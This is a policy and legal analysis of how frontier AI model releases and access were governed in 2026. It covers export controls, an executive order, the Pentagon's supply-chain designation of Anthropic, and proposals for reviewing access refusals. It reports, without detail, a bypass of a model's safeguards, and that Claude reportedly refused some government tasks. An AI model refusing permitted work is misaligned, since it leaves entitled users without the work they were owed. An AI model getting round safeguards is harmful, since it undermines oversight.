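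On December 3 the White House met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board review, that they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

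Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not specify a single testing method. One auditor might spend a month attacking a model's safeguards while another reads the company's paperwork, and both companies could say they had complied. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could narrow the difference. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

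The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under it. But if a company copied its Accord promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking them.

### Should an outsider judge the release?

Most of these rules leave the developer to decide how hard to look for dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains why that is risky. He focuses mainly on lawsuits after an accident and finds two problems with relying on them. The threat of being sued can discourage a developer from investigating a danger, because the investigation creates evidence that victims can later use against it. And a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than its total assets.

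Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would save money by skipping a $2 billion precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the precaution would prevent expected damage worth five times its cost.

Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or independent firms need legal power to make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks diligently and competently before anyone is hurt. Much of his reasoning also applies to frameworks that developers write for themselves. If the developer in the virus case had never run its test, it could truthfully have told Californians that it had no evidence of danger. An expert reading its published summary might notice the missing test, but SB 53 gives no official the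 power to demand that the developer run it.

Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that direct regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous abilities had begun to appear.

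Opponents of substantive review can reply that there is no agreed measure of acceptable risk. If the virus model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, it would cause an average of ten deaths a year. If it also speeds up research that saves 200 lives a year, one official might approve it on those figures. Another might think no company may impose a risk of that size on people who never agreed to it. In practice, experts would also disagree about the 1-in-10,000 estimate.

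Regulators may lack the expertise to resolve such disputes. Ramakrishnan accepts that the leading experts are concentrated in the companies, and that an industry can capture its regulator. Outside evaluators often depend on the developers' goodwill for access to the models, and many used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them.

Review also takes time. A three-month review of Mythos Preview would still have been under way when Mythos 5 was released, and defenders would have gone without Preview during the review.

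These objections are strong against letting an official substitute their own decision for the developer's, but weaker against the check that Ramakrishnan proposes. An inspector does not need a theory of acceptable risk to ask why the developer released the model after its safeguards had failed, or why it included nobody with advanced training in its tests. This would be reasonableness review of the decision to release. An inspector with a right of access could also start while the developer was still testing, which would shorten the delay.

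If a developer investigated thoroughly and reported everything, such an inspector could not stop it from releasing the model, whatever the investigation found. Only a prohibition like SB 1047's or a power like the Commission's could stop the release. The case for such a prohibition or power is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, and the regulator would have to use it before publication.

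### What a refused applicant can do with these laws

The water company that was waiting for Mythos Preview in May 2026 could not have used any of these laws to get it. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations. The AI Act lets companies that build on general-purpose models complain to the AI Office about an infringement, but a developer does not infringe the Act by refusing a customer. Even SB 1047, the strictest of the American bills, would not have given anyone a right to a model that was safe to release.

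SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them and to publish any general restrictions on a model's use. The water company could write to the developer, but the developer would have no duty to reply.

A developer that releases a model too freely may face a fine or an order from the Commission, but one that refuses every applicant breaks none of these rules. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise it to refuse doubtful requests, even where a wrongful refusal would do more harm than a wrongful grant.

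An applicant might get indirect help from Californian law. If a developer put its conditions for access into its safety framework, as Kembery and Reed proposed, and then turned away a firm that met them, the state could penalise it for breaking its own framework. The ban on false statements might also apply if a developer blamed catastrophic risk for a refusal when it wanted to protect a product from competition. The water company could report either violation to the Attorney General, but any penalty would go to the state, and the developer could keep refusing the company access.

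## When a government decides who gets access

During 2026 the US government began to decide who could use certain models. It judged the substance of each case, such as how dangerous a model was or which customers could be trusted with it, but published almost nothing about how it decided. It usually wanted developers to restrict access, but in one dispute it wanted wider access, and the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing the military some uses of Claude.

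### The April objection

In April Anthropic proposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to around 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. Officials were reportedly worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added companies without hindering the government's own use of the model.

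The security worry had some basis. That same week, Anthropic was investigating how a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, and each new partner adds accounts that an outsider could steal. The worry about computing power is more awkward, because the government was also a customer competing for that power. A hospital turned away for that reason would have lost its place to the government, which had helped make the decision.

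No report mentions a legal basis for the objection, and the 70 companies had no decision they could contest. On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 new partners, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. If officials had dropped their objection by then, applicants had no way of knowing why.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the day of that expansion. In it, he told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

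Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, which also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Even a full 30-day review could use up much of the period in which a model is the best available, since the four versions of Mythos from April to November came out about ten weeks apart on average.

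Trump cited his authority under the Constitution and the laws in general, without naming a statute. He added that the section on model releases did not authorise a mandatory licensing system. A voluntary scheme needs little legal authority, since developers are free to ignore it. A compulsory one would have needed an existing statute or a new law, as the online journal Just Security argued. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that, under a voluntary scheme, the government might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part.

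The order gives a refused applicant no remedy. It creates no enforceable right, "substantive or procedural", against the government or anyone else, and it sets up no way to apply. Trump did tell the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The water company that was waiting for Mythos is the sort of organisation he meant.

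### The export-control order

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the kind of licensing requirement that the executive order had disclaimed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

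In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the method exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

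The warning came from a researcher at Amazon and reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon competes with Anthropic. It may have been right to raise the alarm, but an official who acts on a competitor's warning has an extra reason to hear from the accused company. Anthropic was still working out what the complaint was after the deadline had passed.

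Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. As the legal site Lawfare explains, the department can impose this requirement by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

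Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. The legal basis was much less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns particular uses by users from particular countries, whereas Lutnick's ban covered a Canadian lawyer as well as a Russian spy. It is also unclear whether anything was exported. A user abroad sends Fable a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress.

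The department's best reply is probably that rivals can distil a model, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay questions this, noting that the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

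Anthropic had few other ways to challenge the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to state brief grounds for a denial and the usual provisions on judicial review. Olivares, the pilot whom the TSA turned down by email, therefore had a clearer right to reasons than Anthropic did. Export rules allow an appeal to an under secretary at the department, but Lutnick, who outranks him, had signed the letter himself.

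On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" on a list to use Mythos 5, and said that appropriate safeguards were in place. On June 30 he lifted the remaining restrictions. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of national security concerns. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a stricter safeguard, so the order may well have made Fable safer. But the department published no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the original danger was serious or whether the new safeguard removed it.

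### GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. In late June the White House asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Her source said both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company hoped to release the model widely within weeks but set no date.

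OpenAI complied with the request but objected publicly, saying that this kind of process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. The company had little reason to test whether the request was really optional. Fable was still offline when GPT-5.6 launched on June 26, and the same government had just shown how quickly it could take a model away.

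Descriptions of the arrangement also differed. In its announcement, OpenAI referred to partners whose participation it had "shared with the government", which could mean that officials had merely seen a list. Altman implied in his memo that officials were approving the names. A bank left out could not know whether to complain to OpenAI or to the government.

In July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models. A reprint of its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases. But when Lutnick lifted the export order, he had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

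The two statements might just be compatible, because Commerce had imposed a formal licence requirement on Fable and so had something to approve, while OpenAI was legally free to refuse the White House's request. This legal difference did not matter to customers waiting for GPT-5.6.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until August 1 to write the voluntary framework. They finalised it in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it.

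Some of its contents have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that three sources told Axios the government reviews only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer does not release. During the 30-day review, the developer's own employees can make only limited use of the new model.

Leaving out open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because publishing weights is the only form of release that nobody can reverse. Officials may have exempted these models because the framework depends on hosting a model securely during testing, or because they did not want to burden American open-weight developers, but these are guesses while the framework remains unpublished. Those developers could not comment on the exemption because officials largely left them out of the preview that bigger companies received. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review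 framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. A company that has read the rules can design its next model and tests around them, while a newcomer has to learn them by trial and error.

In September, officials reportedly asked developers not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Conner lists sharing with foreign governments as one of the framework's open questions, so it's unclear whether the requests applied a rule in the framework or were separate from it. The institute had made headway against Fable 5's safeguards in a brief test, and a month's delay leaves it less time to find weaknesses that could be fixed before release. It still examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their launch in November.

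| Intervention | Legal basis | Criteria | Reasons | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to 70 more Mythos users, April | None reported | None published | Security and computing power, through the press | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June | General presidential authority | Classified test for models; none for partners | General aims only | Up to 30 days of government access | No enforceable rights |
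| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export-control law, applied in a new way | None published | No details in the letter | About 90 minutes to comply; no end date | Within the department; limited court review |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | A request | None published | Abilities similar to Mythos, through the press | None | None |
| Testing framework, August | The executive order | Unpublished | Unpublished | Reportedly 30 days | None known |
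| Requests about UK testing, September | None reported | None published | None published | Until US testing ended | None known |

### The government's case and its critics

The administration describes all this as cooperation. A White House official told CNN that it was working with developers on "shared approaches", and Trump's order calls the framework voluntary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in May that Mythos's ability to find and patch flaws made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

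There is also a reasonable argument for secrecy. If officials published the exact score at which a model becomes "covered", a developer could train its model to score just below it, and foreign agencies would learn which abilities worried Washington. Holding a hearing also carries a risk. If a bypass really had turned Fable into a tool for attackers, they could have used it throughout the week a hearing might take.

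Critics mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said so on the day it lost Fable, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that recalling dangerous models was appropriate but called the government's approach opaque and "possibly lawless". PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials for dismissing the risks earlier and hiring too few experts.

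The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the choice of target, arguing that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should also have applied them to comparable models from other laboratories. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the June order the preclearance system that Trump had ruled out, with even less process. By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* had concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only.

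The objections extend beyond the effect on Anthropic. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that individual enforcement decisions gradually add up to a rule that nobody has written down or opened to comment. A developer planning its next release has to infer that rule from what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6. With only two cases and no published reasons, it will probably be cautious and give access to fewer customers than the government would have allowed.

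### The Pentagon's penalty

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government was the one seeking access. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

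On March 3 Hegseth formally decided that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. He notified Anthropic by email the next day, and on March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. R Street says this was the first time the government had applied the label to an American company. The designation ends the Pentagon's own purchases and also lets the government forbid its contractors to use Claude.

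Hegseth had made two designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that it was invalid under the statute, and that it was unconstitutional because it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

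The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited occasions on which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. They held that the law did not require malice on Anthropic's part, and rejected its free speech and due process claims.

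Lin examined why officials had acted, while the D.C. Circuit majority focused on whether the evidence could support what they did. The majority's approach is close to ordinary reasonableness review, which permits a great deal of government action. Practically every developer trains its own model and can update it, so the majority's main point would apply to nearly any AI supplier. A military buyer has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order during an operation, and nobody thinks the Pentagon must buy Claude. But the Pentagon can decline to buy it without calling the seller a security threat.

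Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Amodei had met Hegseth before the decision, but a demand to accept a contract term by Friday is not the same as seeing the evidence that a product is a security risk and having a chance to answer it.

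The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expected it to do so, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

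Michael defended the designation on television that same day, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and managing a battlefield, which sounds broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. If the two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused, a neutral finding of fact before the penalty would have been useful.

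### What the Constitution would require of a licensing system

Congress could replace these informal controls with a law requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a powerful model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the constitutional limits such a law would face. They think it could survive a court challenge, provided it included certain procedures.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech is one limit on the government's power to decide who gets access. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. They have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein argued that export-licensing rules unlawfully prevented him from publishing an encryption program, and a federal trial court in California agreed, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect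 courts to protect a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but probably not its weights.

Mark and Scher argue that if the First Amendment does apply, a licensing system would need four safeguards. The law must set clear standards for approval, the agency must decide promptly, a developer must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts waive these requirements for rules that control only the time, place or manner of speech. A test of whether a model will explain how to build a biological weapon would be hard to fit into that category, because it concerns what the model writes. The government might then have to prove that the test was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think that preventing biological attacks could qualify.

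The other limits come from the guarantee that the government will not take away liberty or property without due process of law. Due process normally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much process a company is due, courts weigh the importance of what it stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. In Bell v. Burson (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money, without considering whether they might have been at fault. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider this before suspending a licence.

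In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing later, as when it seizes diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to extend this exception to a dangerous model. Their test only partly supports the June order. If officials honestly feared an imminent wave of attacks, they could justify the 90-minute deadline. But Anthropic stood to lose a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use, and over the weekend an expert could have checked its claim that other public models could find the same flaws. Once the models were off, a quick hearing would have burdened the government very little.

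These protections would help developers much more than the people they turn away. A person needs a legitimate entitlement to claim due process. In Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university did not owe reasons or a hearing to a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended, because hoping for another year gave him no right to it. The water company, too, had only hoped for access to Mythos. Legion, which had a contract to use Fable, might have had a better claim.

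A licensing system would also need a clear mandate from Congress. The Supreme Court now expects explicit authorisation for regulation of great economic or political importance, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The stretched reading of export law in June is therefore a poor basis for permanent controls. Mark and Scher also worry that an agency following all the usual procedures would move too slowly for AI, and they want Congress to relax some of those procedures.

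A voluntary framework avoids almost all of these requirements. As long as OpenAI agrees to limit a release, no official has formally refused anything, so there is no decision for a court to review.

### How control without procedure goes wrong

The government had more power over these releases than any merits reviewer of access decisions is likely to get. It could override a developer in either direction, using classified evidence that nobody else had. This may have led to better decisions in June than a developer would have made alone. But a reviewer with that much power can also make larger mistakes, and most of the usual ways to catch them were missing.

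One risk is bias, because officials may be judging disputes in which the government has a stake. The White House, for example, objected to new Mythos users partly because it wanted computing power for itself, and Hegseth penalised a company for refusing his own department. Anthropic and OpenAI also have conflicts of interest, but a reviewer is supposed to correct for those without adding more. An official from an agency that did not use the models could at least have reviewed both decisions.

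Secret selection can also let the wrong people in. Suppose officials approve customers one at a time without written criteria. A large defence contractor with poor account security may get through because the officials know it, while a careful regional utility they don't know has to wait. If an attacker then steals the contractor's login, investigators will have no standard for identifying what the officials overlooked. Written criteria would protect against wrongly approving the contractor as much as against wrongly keeping the utility out.

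Divided responsibility makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI and the White House could each plausibly tell a refused customer that the other had made the decision. They could fix this without revealing secrets by agreeing that whoever vetoes a customer must sign the refusal and say whether the objection concerns the customer, the model or a shortage of capacity.

The government could still act in an emergency. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately but require him to give the developer written reasons within two days, with any classified part going to a judge. Within a week, an official who had not taken part in the decision would hear the developer's case. The suspension would end after 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it and published a summary of the evidence. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had its hearing by June 19, and Lutnick would have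 had to publish that summary to keep Fable offline beyond June 26.

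## The argument for reviewing refusals on their merits

An applicant whom a developer refuses on safety grounds has almost nobody outside the company to ask for a different answer. The argument for giving such applicants merits review has five premises:

1. A refusal can cause serious harm.
2. The applicant often has no adequate substitute for the model.
3. The developer has interests of its own, which can distort its decision.
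4. A fair procedure alone leaves many wrongful refusals standing.
5. An outside reviewer would prevent more harm by correcting errors than it would cause by adding new ones.

Someone could accept the first four premises, and so agree that there is a problem, but still reject merits review because they think it would make things worse. The premises are also true of only some refusals, so the argument can't justify reviewing every refusal.

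### Harm and substitutes

A wrongful refusal often harms the applicant's customers. If a developer wrongly refuses the security contractor, the water utility's pumps go untested, and the households that depend on them never find out why. Small organisations may lose the most. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) predicted that the restricted release of Mythos would concentrate its defensive benefits among organisations whose security was already among the best.

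Many security professionals doubt that a refusal does so much harm. Vicens reported for Reuters in May (*Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*) that the main difficulty was now confirming flaws, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything, rather than finding them. A researcher with early access to Mythos said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. A water company with two engineers and 500 known flaws would gain little from a model that found 500 more.

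A small security team might still gain something from a more accurate list of flaws. Cisco's head of security told Reuters that Mythos helped experienced staff to reduce false alarms, and a small team needs that even more than a large one. A reviewer could test whether an applicant would benefit by asking how quickly it repaired the last flaws it learned about. An applicant that leaves serious flaws open for a year would have a weak case for access to a tool that finds more.

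Whether an applicant has a substitute depends on its line of work. Anthropic says it lets approved security firms use its restricted models on a customer's behalf, as long as the firm's own staff review the results and the customer never gives the model instructions. The water company could hire one of these firms, but that wouldn't help the contractor, whose business is testing other people's systems.

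An applicant refused by one developer may also get access from a rival. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May, while the European Union was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, OpenAI was offering the European Commission its own new model. But few developers operate at this level, and they may all distrust the same small firm for the same reason.

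The most important substitutes are open-weight models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that these models had closed the gap with the best models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October.

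A tribunal can still be useful when a refused applicant could download a similar model within half a year, because attackers can download it on the same day. Epoch AI also reported that the next version, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. AISI describes the gap before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A defender who is wrongly refused loses that time and can't recover it by downloading the open model later.

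Reviews of refusals need to be quick because open-weight models soon catch up with restricted ones. If a restricted model's lead lasts six months, a two-month review uses up a third of the early access the applicant wanted, so a reviewer would need to decide within a couple of weeks. The case for a refusal also weakens over time, since withholding a model from an applicant protects nobody once criminals have an equally capable one. A developer could promise to reconsider every refusal for an access tier as soon as independent tests show that an open-weight model matches what the tier allows.

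### The developer's interests and its knowledge

When OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted new models in April, Waters wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that an outsider could not tell how much of this was caution and how much was self-interest. The security expert Bruce Schneier told him that Anthropic could not have met the demand for Mythos if it had released the model widely. Waters added that software companies without access would lose customers to rivals that could describe their products as "Mythos-vetted". A developer that can't admit everyone therefore gives a commercial advantage to those it admits.

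A developer with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and it usually knows the most about the danger. It trained the model, has seen how people try to misuse it, and can compare a new applicant with accounts it has already banned. A reviewer who ignored this knowledge would make worse decisions than the developer.

But outsiders can check a developer's judgement even on highly technical questions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development as very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

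METR had no power over Anthropic, but the episode shows how levels of review differ. A reasonableness reviewer limited to Anthropic's original evidence might well have sent the report back. METR considered the question afresh with new evidence, as a merits reviewer does, and confirmed the conclusion. Merits review can therefore save a developer from redoing a correct decision.

The developer's knowledge also gives it much less of an advantage when the dispute is about the applicant. The developer knows no more than anyone else about whether the contractor's engineer had the pump manufacturer's permission to publish his code. A reviewer could defer to the developer on what the model can do and how criminals behave, but decide for itself who the applicant is and what the applicant has done.

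### What a fair procedure leaves uncorrected

A developer can answer on time, give honest reasons, have a second employee review the file and still be wrong. If both employees think that anyone who publishes exploit code is reckless, the contractor will lose both the initial decision and the review.

Some users who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's technical fault ran into further problems when they applied again. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user who had been using the programme for over a month wrote that the new check had declared the account ineligible. Support staff confirmed the original fault but said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user reported that the system wouldn't let them start again after three failed attempts.

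These are the users' own accounts, and they don't prove the fourth premise, because the users never got a fair procedure. An employee with authority to review and correct the file might have been enough. Public bodies often change their decisions when a court makes them decide again, so a developer should probably try a proper internal review before anyone sets up a tribunal.

Internal review won't help where the developer has read everything but weighs it badly, or where it has a reason to exclude the applicant. Nobody knows how many refusals fit either description. A developer could easily estimate the number by giving an outside panel a random sample of 200 refusals that had survived internal review and asking how it would have decided each one. Merits review would hardly be worthwhile if the panel disagreed with four of them, but if it disagreed with 60, the developer would have to explain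 why the panel was wrong.

### How an outside reviewer could do damage

A reviewer needs to see how the developer detects malicious applicants, and any leak would help those applicants. But developers have already shown outsiders material at least as sensitive. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and then approved which confidential facts it could publish.

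Those companies had volunteered, and might be less open with someone who could overrule them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A review panel could reassure them by using a few security-cleared reviewers who read files on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer could remove secrets from the published decision but couldn't stop the panel from publishing who had won.

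Wrongly granting access can also do lasting harm. Criminals have abused Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for simulating cyberattacks, since it appeared in 2012. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports that Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat warnings, cited the program as a cautionary example. Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner did not make real progress against the abuse until 2023.

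Criminals could copy Cobalt Strike and run it themselves, but a developer can cut off a user of a hosted model. The developer can also limit in advance how much damage a user could do. Anthropic normally keeps records of how people in its cyber programme use the models, allows at most 75 users per organisation in the Red Team tier, and bans some activities in every tier, such as denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. A reviewer could order access on the same terms, or on tighter ones, such as five users for the first month. Even five users could keep the exploits they had made, so the reviewer should have no power to order access to the most dangerous abilities.

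Someone must be held responsible if an admitted applicant commits a crime. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to the checks that American banks must run on their customers. The law made banks liable for what criminals did with their money, and choosing not to look was no defence. It would be unfair to hold a developer liable for a customer it had tried to refuse. But the developer might stop watching the account if an order to admit the customer freed it from all liability.

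The law could divide the responsibility. The review body would be responsible for the decision to admit and would carry insurance for it, while the developer would remain liable for careless monitoring and for anything it hid from the reviewer. Remittal avoids most of this difficulty because the developer still makes the final decision.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers might stop offering restricted access. A company that doesn't want outsiders overruling it could keep its best model internal, or release only a version with every safeguard on. Giving one contractor a hearing would then have ended access for two hundred Glasswing partners. No statute currently requires developers to run restricted-access programmes, so the threat is credible.

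A legislature could encourage developers to accept review by offering them liability protection in return. It could also limit the reviewer to the developer's own published criteria, so that the reviewer could not force the developer to run a broader programme than it had planned. But the developer could then write criteria that exclude its competitors, and the reviewer would have to enforce them. Some weakness of this kind in review is probably unavoidable as long as developers offer restricted access voluntarily.

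### Comparing the errors

The fifth premise depends on how many errors of each kind a reviewer makes and how harmful those errors are. In an example with invented rates, a developer refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly.

Every refused applicant asks for review. Under merits review, the reviewer reverses 14 of the 20 wrongful refusals, but also 8 of the 80 sound ones. Under remittal, the developer decides again and reverses only 6 of the wrongful refusals and, on average, 1.6 of the sound ones.

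Suppose wrongly refusing an applicant does one unit of harm and wrongly admitting one does *k* units, so that if *k* is 3, a wrongful admission does three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals that remain | Wrongful grants added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Remittal | 14 | 1.6 | 14 + 1.6*k* |
| Merits review | 6 | 8 | 6 + 8*k* |

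Merits review costs less than remittal when 6 + 8*k* < 14 + 1.6*k*, which simplifies to *k* < 1.25. Remittal costs less than no reversal when 14 + 1.6*k* < 20, which simplifies to *k* < 3.75. Merits review is therefore best when *k* is below 1.25, remittal is best between 1.25 and 3.75, and leaving every refusal in place is best above 3.75.

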